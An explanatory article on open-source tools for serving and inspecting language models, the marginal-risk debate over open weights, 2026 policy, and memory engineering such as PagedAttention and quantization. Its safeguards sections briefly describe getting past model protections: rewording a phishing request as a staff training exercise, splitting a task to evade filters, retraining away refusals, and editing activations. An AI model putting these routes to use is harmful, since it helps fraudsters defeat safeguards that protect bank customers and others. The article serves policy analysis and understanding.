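# Open-source tools for serving and inspecting large language models: access and safe use

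## What serving and inspection tools do, and where safeguards sit

Large language models continue text, and people use them to answer questions, write code and hold conversations. Most users reach one through a company's website or app. Since 2022, programmers have also built two kinds of free software for working with models directly. A serving framework loads a trained model and uses it to answer requests, on a laptop or on rented servers. An inspection tool reads the numbers a model computes while producing an answer, and can change them before the answer comes out. The tools described here are open source, so anyone may download, use and alter their code.

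### A model as a file

A language model is stored as one or more files of numbers called weights, or parameters. The developer sets these numbers by training, which adjusts them repeatedly until the model predicts text well. In *Qwen3.6-27B*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) gave the sizes of two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. One with 27 billion weights was a 55.6-gigabyte download, or about two bytes per weight, and an older one with 397 billion took up 807 gigabytes. Willison ran a 16.8-gigabyte copy of the smaller model, shrunk by quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits. When its successor came out that August, Willison called 27 billion weights an excellent size for a reasonably powerful laptop in *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things*.

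The file does nothing until a program runs it, which engineers call inference. The program first cuts the user's text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The tokens then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer combines the numbers it receives with its share of the weights and passes on a new list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The documentation of nnsight, one of the inspection tools described below, includes an example using GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019. The prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" becomes ten tokens, and each layer outputs a list of 768 numbers for each token. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's activations into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and in this example "Paris" scores highest. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and starts the next pass, so a reply of 300 tokens takes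 roughly 300 passes.

A conversation does not change the weights file, and the developer learns of it only if software sends back a record. Activations exist only during the run, so a program that records them must copy them while the model is computing.

### Serving frameworks

A serving framework provides an inference loop that works for many models, so programmers don't have to write it by hand for each one, as researchers often did. It loads the weights into memory, converts text to tokens and back, runs the model repeatedly to generate text, and shares the hardware among several users at a time. Much of the engineering goes into managing memory, because the machine has to hold both the weights and a growing store of results for the tokens it has already processed.

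Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp on 10 March 2023. His stated aim was to run LLaMA, Meta's new language model, on a MacBook. The next day, Willison wrote in *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment* that this mattered because LLaMA was capable, but its weights were of little use to people who could not run them on a personal laptop. A group at the University of California, Berkeley released vLLM a few months later for heavier traffic. It has since become a shared industry project under the Linux Foundation, and according to PyTorch's *vLLM* page it now supports hundreds of models on data-centre hardware from several manufacturers. Ollama, released in July 2023, builds on llama.cpp and adds a catalogue of models that users can fetch by name. SGLang, another framework for heavy traffic, dates from January 2024.

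Turning a downloaded model into a working service takes very little typing. *vLLM*, the post by Kwon, Li and colleagues that launched the software, gives one command to install it and another to start a web server that runs a chosen model. The sample request sends the words "San Francisco is a" to that server and asks for at most seven more tokens. It follows the format that OpenAI uses for its own paid service, so a developer with an application written for OpenAI's models can often switch it to a private server by changing an address and a model name. The example works without a password, key or account name, though an operator can require one. The address in the example is reachable only from the same machine, but an operator who opens it to the internet without adding a login creates an exposed server, which strangers can use.

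### Inspection tools

Anyone who sends text to a model and reads the reply has black-box access. White-box access also includes the weights and activations, and inspection tools make it practical. Most of these tools rely on hooks, small functions that run whenever the model reaches a chosen point in its computation. A hook can copy the activations at that point, or overwrite them so that every later layer works from the altered values.

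By 2021, Anthropic had built Garçon, an internal system for inspecting models. In the notes to TransformerLens, Neel Nanda recalls that when he left the company's interpretability team, independent researchers had plenty of good free software for using and training models but very little for examining their internals. He wrote TransformerLens in 2022 to fill that gap. The library now loads more than 9,000 models and lets users store any internal activation, or edit, remove or replace it during a run. Other tools followed, including baukit (2022), pyvene (2024) and Penzai (2024).

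NNsight lets a researcher write an experiment as ordinary program code and run it either locally or on a remote cluster, the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF). In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) demonstrated it on Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with eight billion weights. They gave the model the prompt "The truth is the" and forced three internal units in one layer to a high value. This made the model produce "lie" instead of "truth", with no change to the prompt or the weights. Researchers call this steering. They also use stored activations to train probes, which predict some property of the text or the model's behaviour, and sparse autoencoders, which try to break activations down into readable features.

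For some years, separate programs handled serving and inspection. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues wrote in 2024 that vLLM and its main rivals offered only black-box access, and in the summer of 2026 Ko and Chen, in *vLLM.hook*, still described support for reading and changing internals in such engines as limited. Their project, from IBM, is a plug-in that adds this support to vLLM. The UK government's AI Security Institute hosts the code of another plug-in, *vLLM-Lens*, which works with open models of up to a trillion weights. The user adds an extra instruction to an ordinary request, and the server returns the activations along with the text. NNsight now has a vLLM version too. The same running server can therefore answer users and give a researcher internal readings, if its operator has installed the extra code.

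Programmers sometimes call reading a model's internal state with a tool "introspection", and the documentation of both TransformerLens and vLLM.hook uses the word this way. In research on language models, the word can also mean a model's report about itself. If a user asks a model whether its last answer was honest, the reply is more generated text and may be wrong. A tool's reading comes from the computation and doesn't depend on the model's account of it, but a researcher still has to interpret the reading, such as 768 numbers per token, and can misread it. Below, "introspection" means only a tool's reading of a model's internal state.

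### Open-source tools and open-weight models

An open-source tool is program code and contains no model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, whether or not the developer has also published the training data and code. Tools and models are licensed separately. Gerganov published llama.cpp under a permissive licence while Meta was giving the LLaMA weights only to researchers it approved one by one, although copies had already leaked. Model licences still vary. Alibaba released its 27-billion-weight model of August 2026 under a standard open-source licence, while Meta's Llama 4 comes with an acceptable-use policy.

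Open-source tools and open-weight models can exist without each other. A company can use vLLM to serve a model it never releases, or sell access to an open-weight model through its own software. No inspection tool can give outsiders access to the internals of a model whose weights are private. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues name this as a key limitation of their system, which cannot inspect GPT-4 or Claude, though they argue that the companies could offer such access without releasing the weights.

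Once a developer has published a model's weights, a skilled programmer can run, retrain and examine them with general-purpose software, and no later decision by the maintainers of llama.cpp or TransformerLens can undo that. These tools reduce the skill, time and money needed. Serving frameworks are therefore only part of the cause of what people do with open-weight models. They still matter, because weights that only specialists can run are less available than weights that run with a single command.

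### Three places for safeguards

Safeguards against misuse can sit in a model's weights, around the model, or in the service people use to reach it. Where a safeguard sits largely determines who can remove it.

Safeguards in the weights come from training. After a model has learned to predict text, its developer trains it further on examples of refusing harmful requests. The resulting tendency to refuse is stored in the weights, so every copy of the file has it. A user may get round it by rewording the request, and someone who holds the file can weaken it by training the model again; an early catalogue from Ollama listed an "uncensored" Llama 2 next to the ordinary one. A white-box tool that can change activations can also change the ones that lead to a refusal. In their ethics statement, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues warn that transparency may help people exploit a model's vulnerabilities.

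An input filter checks the user's text before the model processes it, and an output filter checks the reply before the user sees it. Some filters are lists of forbidden patterns, and others are language models. Both kinds are programs separate from the model, so a person who downloads the weights doesn't get them unless the developer also publishes them and the person chooses to install them.

At the service level, a company can require an account and a means of payment, cap the number of requests, keep logs and ban customers. These measures work across many requests, which filters and refusals mostly can't. A person who splits a harmful job into twenty innocent-looking questions may pass every filter and meet no refusal, but the log will still contain all twenty questions together.

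### One request by two routes

Suppose that someone wants an email that poses as a bank's fraud department and asks customers for their passwords.

The person first tries a hosted model, which a company runs and offers over the internet. This requires an account, which links the request to an email address and perhaps a bank card. An input filter may block the message or, if it doesn't, the model may refuse. If the person rewords the request as a training exercise for bank staff and the model complies, an output filter may still catch the finished email. If that fails too, the company has a record of the exchange, which it can find later when a victim or the police complain, and it can close the account. Any of these steps can fail, and a company that keeps short logs or reviews few of them will miss a lot. But the person has to get past all of them, and each failed attempt adds to the record.

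Now the same person downloads an open-weight model and runs it at home. Willison (2023) noted that Ollama, then new, downloaded Meta's Llama 2 without an account or a waiting list. Some models do require a login before the download, but this only records who downloaded the file, not how they use it later. The model runs on the person's own computer, and requests aren't filtered unless the person has installed a filter. The model may well refuse a request, since its refusal training is in the weights, but this is the only one of the developer's safeguards still in place. The person can reword the request repeatedly without meeting a rate limit, or switch to a copy that someone has trained not to refuse. Any log the program keeps is on the person's own disk, and there is no account to close.

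Later defences remain in both cases. The email must still get past a spam filter, and the bank may notice the stolen logins. The law applies equally, although an investigator has less evidence when no company holds a record.

The missing log that shields this person also protects the privacy of honest users, which is a main reason they run models locally. A hospital or law firm may not be free to send its files to an outside company, and *Compression at the Edge* (Alexiuk, Han and colleagues, 2026) notes that local execution keeps data on the user's machine.

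Many arrangements fall between the two routes. Since September 2025, Ollama has offered models in its own data centres through the same program that runs them locally, so whether a model is self-hosted now depends on whose hardware runs it. A company that rents out access to someone else's open-weight model can keep its own accounts and logs, though its rules may be looser than the developer's. More unusually, NDIF lets researchers read and edit the activations of very large models. They need a key and can use a model only if its provider has authorised them, and they work on a copy of the weights and cannot alter the shared original. Deep inspection therefore does not require self-hosting, and a service can offer it while keeping some control over who takes part.

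Three questions follow. How much do serving and inspection tools widen access beyond what releasing the weights already allowed? What does inspecting a model's internals add to oversight beyond what a reviewer could learn from its outputs? And how much does easier access change misuse, given that a determined person can also try a hosted model or manage without any model?

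## The argument over access and marginal risk

The marginal risk of an open model is the expected harm with the model minus the expected harm without it. For example, a fraudster who writes a phishing email with a self-hosted model might have written much the same email with a hosted model, or alone. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes a six-step method for assessing marginal risk, based on threat modelling in computer security. The paper covers the release of weights, so judging a serving tool also requires comparing the expected harm with and without the tool.

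### Six steps, applied to phishing

1. Identify the threat. The analyst names the attacker, the attacker's resources and the method. Here, a person with little technical skill wants thousands of personalised emails that pose as a bank and ask for passwords.
2. Estimate the existing risk without open models. Criminals sent such emails long before language models existed, and they can still copy old templates. The analyst needs a figure, such as how much money bank customers already lose this way each year.
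3. Examine the existing defences. Mail providers filter messages, operating systems warn about suspicious links, and a bank can block an unusual login. A filter can catch a phishing email whether a person or a model wrote it.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. A fluent email alone is weak evidence, because it may never reach an inbox. A rise in successful frauds that analysts could trace to open models would be much stronger. An analyst who compares open release with a hosted service must also check how well the service's safeguards work, since users get round those too.
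5. Ask how easily defenders could respond. Mail providers might tighten their checks on senders, or use language models to recognise fraud.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. One assumption is that writing was the hard part. If most would-be phishers lack addresses or an account to receive stolen money, better prose won't help them much.

Kapoor and colleagues scored Julian Hazell's 2023 paper on spear phishing, which is phishing tailored to its recipient. Hazell had described the threat clearly and given examples of successful scams, but had not estimated the total damage that such scams already do. Kapoor and colleagues found little in the paper on how well existing protections work, and no analysis of how open models would get past them. They scored seven misuse studies in all, one for each type of misuse, and found six incomplete in some way. They stressed that these gaps left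 the studies insufficient to show an added risk, but did not make them wrong. With only one study per type, the scores are a poor guide to the wider literature, and researchers have since run controlled trials.

In the first of their two worked examples, finding security flaws in software, they judged the marginal risk low, partly because free tools for this already existed. When they showed vulnerable code to ChatGPT, a hosted model, and to the open-weight Llama 2, both found the flaw. In the second, sexual images of real people made without consent, they judged the marginal risk considerable. Users had adapted open image models to depict particular people and shared the adapted models with non-experts, who could run them on an ordinary laptop.

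The finding on software flaws dates from February 2024 and depends on a comparison that has since changed. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on China, cited an American developer's September claim that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview. Anthropic had held Mythos Preview back from general release in April. The claim comes from a competitor, though a US standards agency also called Zhipu's model the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. If the claim is right, the open model adds more risk than Llama 2 did, because the public cannot use an equivalent hosted model instead.

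The six steps do not settle whether to release a model. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no way to weigh benefits against risks and cannot cover dangers nobody has thought of.

### What an easy tool adds

Comparing three situations helps separate the effect of a serving tool from the effect of releasing the weights. In the first, a would-be phisher can use only a hosted model. In the second, a developer has released the weights of a similar model, but only specialists can run them. In the third, a serving tool lets novices run the same weights with one command. The release accounts for the difference between the first two situations, and the tool accounts for the difference between the last two.

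How much the tool contributes depends on how many people lacked only technical skill. The table shows two imaginary countries, each with 1,000 would-be phishers. All the numbers are invented.

| Invented numbers | Country A | Country B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Can succeed with a hosted model or no model | 600 | 200 |
| Need open weights and can run them unaided | 50 | 50 |
| Need open weights and lack only the skill to run them | 10 | 400 |
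| Lack something else, such as addresses or a way to collect the money | 340 | 350 |
| **Successful phishers with hosted models only** | **600** | **200** |
| **Successful phishers once specialists can run open weights** | **650** | **250** |
| **Successful phishers once novices have an easy tool** | **660** | **650** |

The tool adds 10 phishers in Country A and 400 in Country B, although the software and the weights are identical. Police who counted phishers only at the end would find 660 in Country A and 650 in Country B, and could not tell from those totals how many the tool had added. They would also need to know what had been stopping people before the tool was available.

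Headcounts also leave out extra output from people who were already succeeding. If the tool saved Country A's first 650 phishers enough time to send 2% more emails each, the extra emails would equal the work of 13 more phishers, more than the 10 newcomers. On the other hand, a specialist might run a model as a paid service for novices. Some of Country B's 400 could then succeed without installing anything, and the tool's own share would shrink.

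We need evidence to determine where a real form of misuse falls between these two countries. Non-consensual sexual images look closer to Country B, since the abuser needs little besides a photograph and working software. Phishing may be closer to Country A, because a phisher needs addresses and a way to collect the money as well as the text.

The same reasoning applies to honest users. A small clinic that wants to summarise its notes in private may lack only software that its staff can install. If most honest users lack only the software, and most criminals lack something else too, an easy tool helps many more honest users than criminals. It can still do more harm than good if a few of those criminals cause enormous damage.

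### The case for openness

More than 200 companies and organisations signed Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* in July 2026. The signatories included Ollama, its rival LM Studio, and LMSYS, the group behind SGLang. They asked US policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models, citing some of the same benefits that Kapoor and colleagues had listed two years earlier.

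Open weights support research. Much work on interpretability and safety needs them, and a scientist cannot repeat an experiment on a hosted model that its developer has retired. Filters on a hosted service can also block legitimate studies, such as those on how toxic speech spreads. Critics can reply that a shared service like NDIF could give researchers the access they need without making the weights public. Many questions about bias also require the training data, which developers of open-weight models often do not release. Research with open weights can help attackers as well. Kapoor and colleagues list a study in which researchers used open models to devise attacks that then worked on closed ones.

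Privacy and control matter most to organisations with sensitive data. In CNN's *Open vs. closed* (2026), Pierre Stock of the French developer Mistral said that regulated industries such as finance were especially keen on open models, partly because firms could use them to build their own cybersecurity defences. This is a strong argument for good models that run locally, but a weaker one for releasing the most capable models, since a modest model can summarise a patient's notes or sort a law firm's files.

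On competition, the letter's signatories argue that customers who can move a model between suppliers will pay less and avoid being tied to one supplier. Kapoor and colleagues thought this plausible but found the economic benefits largely undocumented, and they doubted that open models would make the chip market less concentrated. Companies on both sides have a financial interest in the outcome. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* notes that Microsoft and Google, which both signed the letter, sell access to open models through their own services. It also cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI and Anthropic were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese open models, whose low prices hurt their business, even though OpenAI had signed the letter.

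The signatories' security argument is that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability, and that many outside testers will find flaws a single company would miss. But defenders have to close every flaw, because an attacker needs only one. Kapoor and colleagues were reassuring about software flaws on the assumption that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, and that advantage disappears once the best tool is a public download. The argument is weaker still outside software. Anthropic declined to sign, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, objected that capable open models could help people turn public information into biological weapons, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*. A software company can sometimes ship a patch within days, but nobody can protect a population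 against a new pathogen that fast.

### Recall, and the sum of small steps

Even the letter's signatories concede that weights are beyond the developer's control after release. A developer can still withdraw a hosted model. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, recounts that on 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to two of its models. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both off worldwide. The next day, according to the legal site Lawfare, Zhipu (under its other name, Z.ai) released the weights of its GLM-5.2 model and advertised access without borders. No government order could have the same effect on the copies people then downloaded.

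The power to recall a model matters most when nobody knows how dangerous it is, because the developer can correct a bad guess. A developer who wrongly keeps weights private can still publish them later, but cannot take them back once they are published. Defenders of openness have two fair replies. First, the power to recall is useful only if the company notices misuse and acts, and Kapoor and colleagues describe it as something closed developers can do "in theory". Second, the June order cut off every honest customer overnight, and avoiding that kind of dependence is one reason to run a model locally.

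Another objection is that the marginal method can miss the combined effect of many releases or tools. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ten successive releases each raise the number of successful attackers by 5%. An analyst who compares each release with the situation just before it will find a small effect every time, yet after all ten the number has grown by about 63%. Similarly, if several programs do the same job, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, because its users will switch to another. Each maker in Country B could then truthfully say that its own program adds hardly any phishers, even though the programs together add 400.

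This objection is sound, but the method can accommodate it. Kapoor and colleagues allow other baselines, including hypothetical ones, so an analyst could compare against a fixed date, such as the end of 2022, or a world with no easy tools. The same total has to include benefits and defences. A large total doesn't show that one maker's restraint would help, since its users would still have the other programs. Only measures that cover all the makers could reduce the total, and they would come too late for code that people have already copied.

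### Who is responsible

In January 2026, after two security companies had studied thousands of self-hosted model servers open to the internet, Reuters asked several parties who should answer for misuse. Newsmax carried the report. Rachel Adams, who heads the Global Center on AI Governance, said responsibility is shared once a model is released. She said developers are not to blame for every misuse, but they "retain an important duty of care to anticipate foreseeable harms" and should document risks and provide tools to reduce them. A Meta spokesperson declined to answer questions about developers' responsibilities and pointed to the company's protection tools and its guide to responsible use. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who leads the Microsoft team that attacks the company's own AI systems to find weaknesses, said Microsoft tests models before release, including for risks on self-hosted servers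 exposed to the internet. He also called for a shared commitment from "creators, deployers, researchers, and security teams". Ollama, whose software ran the servers in the study, did not respond.

Shared responsibility is hard to enforce unless someone specifies each party's duties. Kapoor and colleagues observed that there were no established norms for dividing responsibility between the developers and users of open models. They also argued that open developers could hardly comply with rules making them responsible for downstream use, because they cannot see it. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, published in Tech Policy Press, argues that the law should require developers to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level whether or not they publish the weights. These positions are less opposed than they seem, because a developer can test a model and decline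 to release it, even though it cannot supervise the model after release. Similarly, the maker of a serving tool can choose safe default settings, and the person who runs the server can add a login.

### Legal duties in late 2026

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, published the US government's first full review of the question in July 2024. It used the marginal-risk approach, advised against restricting open weights at that time, and recommended that the government gather evidence and be ready to act if risks grew. A January 2025 export rule controlled the weights of some advanced models but exempted published weights. *The Open Weight Paradox*, a forum post critical of the exemption, quotes officials' reasoning that the benefits of publication "currently outweigh the risks". The government never enforced the rule and formally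 rescinded it in November 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

An international panel of experts wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026* under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. According to the report, open weights help researchers and groups with few resources, but nobody can recall the weights after release, and users can remove their safeguards more easily. The panel's mandate excludes policy recommendations, so the report does not assign duties to anyone.

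The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, exempts developers from certain documentation duties if they release a general-purpose model under a free licence and publish its weights, architecture and usage information. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

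In the United States, President Trump signed an order in June 2026 for a voluntary government review of advanced models before release. The order also tells prosecutors to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*). In August officials told companies that the review would leave out open-weight models, according to unnamed sources in The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* that officials were considering whether to include them later. The government had still not published the framework in mid-October, and Conner (2026) complained in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders therefore could not check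 which models it covered. On 24 November a White House official restated the administration's "strong support" for open weights.

That support is mainly for American models. An order made public in October bans the Chinese developer DeepSeek from federal civilian systems. The House committees want to extend the ban to all Chinese models in federal systems and contracts, and to fund a national open-weight initiative, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. China may also restrict supply. Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (2026) describes draft export controls that could cover the country's largest and highest-ranked models. If the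 controls take effect, they could limit future releases, but not the use of weights already abroad.

Six large American companies have also signed a voluntary White House accord. They agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of December 2026 and to have minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The signers include Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, which have all released open-weight models.

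As far as their published terms show, none of these American measures puts a duty on someone for making a serving framework. A federal agency must keep DeepSeek off its systems regardless of which program would run it, and breaking into a bank's computers is the same crime whatever software is used. The EU's AI Act requires companies that supply parts for a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, to agree in writing to give the system's provider the information and technical access it needs. The Act exempts makers of free, open-source tools and components from this duty, unless the component is itself a general-purpose model.

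The Cyber Resilience Act, another European law from 2024, does apply to some of these tools. It requires manufacturers of commercial software to fix vulnerabilities and ship secure default settings, and most of its duties are due to start in December 2027. Foundations that support open-source projects have lighter duties, and volunteers who earn nothing from their code have none. A company that sells a product built on a serving framework may therefore have to ship it with settings that prevent unauthorized access. The law does not make the company responsible for what its customers ask a model to write.

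## Engineering tests of serving software

Engineers can measure two physical obstacles to running a model: how many people one machine can serve at a time, and how big a machine the model needs. Both usually depend mainly on memory.

### Why memory runs out first

Each layer of a language model has a step called attention, in which the newest token uses information from the tokens before it. The layer computes three lists of numbers for every token, called the query, key and value. It compares the newest token's query with every earlier token's key, and the closer the match, the more that earlier token's value counts in the result. Earlier keys and values stay the same as the reply grows, so serving software stores them in memory, in what is called the KV cache, rather than recomputing them for each new token.

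Kwon, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention*, calculated its size for OPT-13B, a Meta model with 13 billion parameters. Each token needs one key and one value in each of 40 layers. Each key or value is a list of 5,120 numbers, and each number takes two bytes:

2 × 5,120 × 40 × 2 bytes = 819,200 bytes, or about 800 KB

OPT-13B can handle at most 2,048 tokens at a time, so one full-length conversation needs about 1.6 GB of cache. The group ran the model on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU) with 40 GB of memory. The weights took 26 GB, and 12 GB was available for the cache, enough for about 15,700 tokens.

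Newer models need less cache per token. *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture* (Anwar and Keshvadi, 2026) gives a figure of 128 KB for Llama 3.1 8B, in which several query heads share the same keys and values. But users send longer texts than they did in 2023, and a 16,000-token document still takes up about 2 GB of cache.

The cache also affects speed. A GPU can process all the tokens of a prompt together, a step engineers call prefill, but the model has to produce its reply one token at a time. For each new token, the GPU reads every weight from memory again, which leaves much of its arithmetic hardware idle. If ten requests run as a batch, one reading of the weights yields ten tokens in little more time than one. But each request needs its own cache, so the memory left over after the weights limits the size of the batch.

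### PagedAttention and continuous batching

Reply lengths are unpredictable, so serving systems before vLLM reserved an unbroken block of memory for each request, often large enough for the longest text the model allowed. If every request needs 500 tokens but the software reserves 2,048 slots for each, the A100's 15,700 slots hold 7 requests, and about three-quarters of the reserved memory stays empty. If each request takes only the 500 slots it uses, the same memory holds about 31 requests.

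PagedAttention, the method at the centre of vLLM, adapts a technique that operating systems use to share memory among programs. The software divides the cache memory into equal blocks, which hold 16 tokens each by default. A block table records where each request's blocks are, so they can lie anywhere in memory. Kwon and colleagues give an example with four-token blocks. A prompt of seven tokens takes two blocks, numbers 7 and 1, and leaves one slot free. The first token of the reply fills that slot. The next token needs a new block, so the software takes a free one, number 3, and adds it to the table. When the reply ends, other requests can use all three blocks.

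A request can waste only part of its last block. With the default block size, a 500-token request takes 32 blocks, or 512 slots, so the A100 in the example holds 30 such requests, not 31.

Requests can also share blocks. If a user asks for three different replies to one prompt, three block tables can point to the same stored copy of the prompt. A counter tracks how many replies are using each block. When the software needs to write to a shared block for one reply, it copies the block and writes to the copy, a technique called copy-on-write. A company that puts the same long instructions before every customer's message can store those instructions once.

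Allocating memory on demand means it can fill up while replies are still growing. When this happens, vLLM interrupts the requests that arrived last and either moves their cache to the computer's main memory or discards it and recomputes it later.

Continuous batching reduces idle places in a batch by removing finished requests and admitting new ones after every pass. In a simple system, a batch of requests starts and finishes together. If one reply takes 20 tokens and another takes 500, the short one's place sits idle for 480 passes while new users wait. Continuous batching came from an earlier system, Orca, and Kwon and colleagues combined it with their paged cache.

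### The 2023 results

Kwon and colleagues tested OPT models with 13, 66 and 175 billion parameters and a LLaMA model with 13 billion. They took the lengths of prompts and replies from shared ChatGPT conversations and from a set of shorter instructions. They then sent requests at random times and at increasing rates, and recorded how long replies took per token. Every system has a maximum request rate it can handle, above which the queue and the wait keep growing.

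The earlier systems stored actual tokens in only 20.4% to 38.2% of their cache memory. At a similar speed for each user, vLLM handled 2 to 4 times as many requests overall, though individual results varied widely. On the ChatGPT conversations, it sustained 2.7 to 8 times the request rate of a version of Orca that always reserved memory for the maximum length. It sustained 1.7 to 2.7 times the rate of a version that knew the length of every reply beforehand, which is impossible in practice.

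Orca was not publicly available, so the group wrote its own version and had to guess how the original managed memory. PagedAttention made the attention calculation 20–26% slower because the GPU had to look up scattered blocks. Its overall gain came from larger batches and shrank when memory was plentiful. When the 175-billion-parameter model ran on eight large GPUs with short instructions, two of the three Orca versions could also run large batches, and arithmetic became the bottleneck.

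The choice of baseline matters even more for the headline figure in the launch post by Kwon and colleagues, which claimed up to 24 times the throughput of Hugging Face Transformers. Transformers is a general library for running models and was not designed for heavy traffic. The advantage over Hugging Face's dedicated serving program was 2.2 to 3.5 times. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) includes an incidental measurement showing a smaller gain over the plain Hugging Face software, about five times (14.1 requests per second against 2.8), for a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on one A100.

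LMSYS, a small research group, was running a public chatbot site on a limited number of university-sponsored GPUs. According to the vLLM launch post, switching to vLLM halved the number of GPUs the group needed for the same traffic, which averaged 30,000 requests a day. This is the makers' own account, but it shows that groups with many users and little hardware gain most from better batching.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

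Other programs soon adopted the same methods. *SiliconBench* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes paged caches and continuous batching as standard on Nvidia hardware. Recent tests therefore compare fairly similar programs, and the results depend heavily on settings, hardware and load.

Anwar and Keshvadi show how misleading a simple speed comparison can be. They ran vLLM and SGLang with Llama 3.1 8B on one 24 GB GPU and simulated groups of AI agents sending long prompts with mostly identical beginnings. With default settings and prompts of 8,192 tokens, vLLM's typical wait for the first token was 64 times as long as SGLang's.

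Much of SGLang's advantage over vLLM in Anwar and Keshvadi's tests came from a scheduling setting. SGLang split long prompts into chunks of 2,048 tokens and processed them alongside other users' replies, while vLLM processed each long prompt in one go and made every other reply wait. When Anwar and Keshvadi turned on chunking in vLLM too, 78% of the gap in capacity disappeared at the load where it had been largest, along with 30–67% of the gap in waiting time. Caching had seemed the obvious explanation, because vLLM reuses the shared beginning of prompts in whole blocks of 16 tokens, while SGLang matches it token by token. SGLang kept an advantage for its slowest requests, possibly because it first admits requests whose prompts are mostly in the cache already. The tests used old versions of both programs, and newer versions of vLLM turn on chunking by default where possible.

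Waiting times also exaggerate small differences in speed on a busy server. At one load, the two programs differed by less than 5% in throughput once the settings matched, but the typical wait was 12 times longer on one than on the other. If 100 requests arrive every minute, a server that can handle only 96 will have 240 requests in its queue after an hour. A new user then waits two and a half minutes, and after two hours the wait is five minutes. A longer test therefore makes the slower program look worse, even though its speed is the same.

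The speed ranking of serving programs can reverse as the number of simultaneous requests grows. *Inference Validation for Regulated AI* (2026) compared vLLM with TensorRT-LLM, Nvidia's own serving software, on an eight-billion-parameter model. TensorRT-LLM was 35% faster with one request at a time, but vLLM was 19% faster with 100 at once, perhaps because TensorRT-LLM by default admits fewer requests at a time so that it never has to interrupt one. In *Bench360*, Stuhlmann, Fadel Argerich and Fürst (2025) tested four programs on three GPUs and concluded that no single set-up was best. SGLang processed large batches fastest on the two slower GPUs, while vLLM was fastest on the third and handled many simultaneous users best. LMDeploy started up quickest.

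For access, the differences between these rivals matter less than the step from a plain library to any of them.

Many comparisons leave out llama.cpp, the program most relevant to a person with a laptop. Stuhlmann and colleagues excluded it and Ollama because both use a different file format. Zhang and colleagues included both in a test of nine programs on an Apple computer with 64 GB of memory, using a very small model (0.6 billion parameters) and raising the load from 1 to 16 simultaneous requests. Only the Apple version of vLLM more than doubled its output on both chat and agent tasks, but Ollama came within 1% of it at 16 chat requests. SGLang's Apple version handled one prompt at a time and could not run two newer families of models that SGLang supports on Nvidia hardware, so good performance in a data centre is a poor guide to performance on a Mac.

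PagedAttention may not help much when someone runs a single conversation at home. *ProfInfer* (2026) calls it unsuitable for phones, which usually handle one request at a time. But personal use is changing. Zhang and colleagues note that one coding agent may send 4 to 16 requests at once to a program on its owner's computer.

### Quantization

Better batching lets more people share a machine that can already hold the model. For someone whose computer cannot hold it, the weights have to shrink. A simple rule gives the memory they need:

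memory in bytes = parameters × bits per weight / 8

Developers usually publish weights with 16 bits each, and quantization rounds them to fewer bits. Four bits can represent 16 values, such as the whole numbers from −8 to 7. To store the weights 0.12, −0.70, 0.33 and 0.04 with a scale of 0.1, the software divides each by 0.1 and rounds to the nearest whole number, which gives 1, −7, 3 and 0. When the model runs, the software multiplies these numbers by the scale.

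| Original weight | Divided by 0.1 | Stored number | Restored weight |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.12 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.1 |
| −0.70 | −7.0 | −7 | −0.7 |
| 0.33 | 3.3 | 3 | 0.3 |
| 0.04 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.0 |

The four weights take 16 bits instead of 64, plus some space for the scale. Three have changed slightly, and the smallest has become zero. A finer scale of 0.05 would preserve it, but then −0.70 would become −14, which does not fit in four bits. So one large weight makes the rounding coarser for all the weights that share its scale.

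For this reason, llama.cpp uses multiple scales per layer. Its basic 4-bit format gives every group of 32 weights its own scale, as *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) explains. Each scale takes 16 bits, so the format uses 4.5 bits per weight in total. Newer formats arrange the scales in two levels and can use more bits for some parts of the model than for others.
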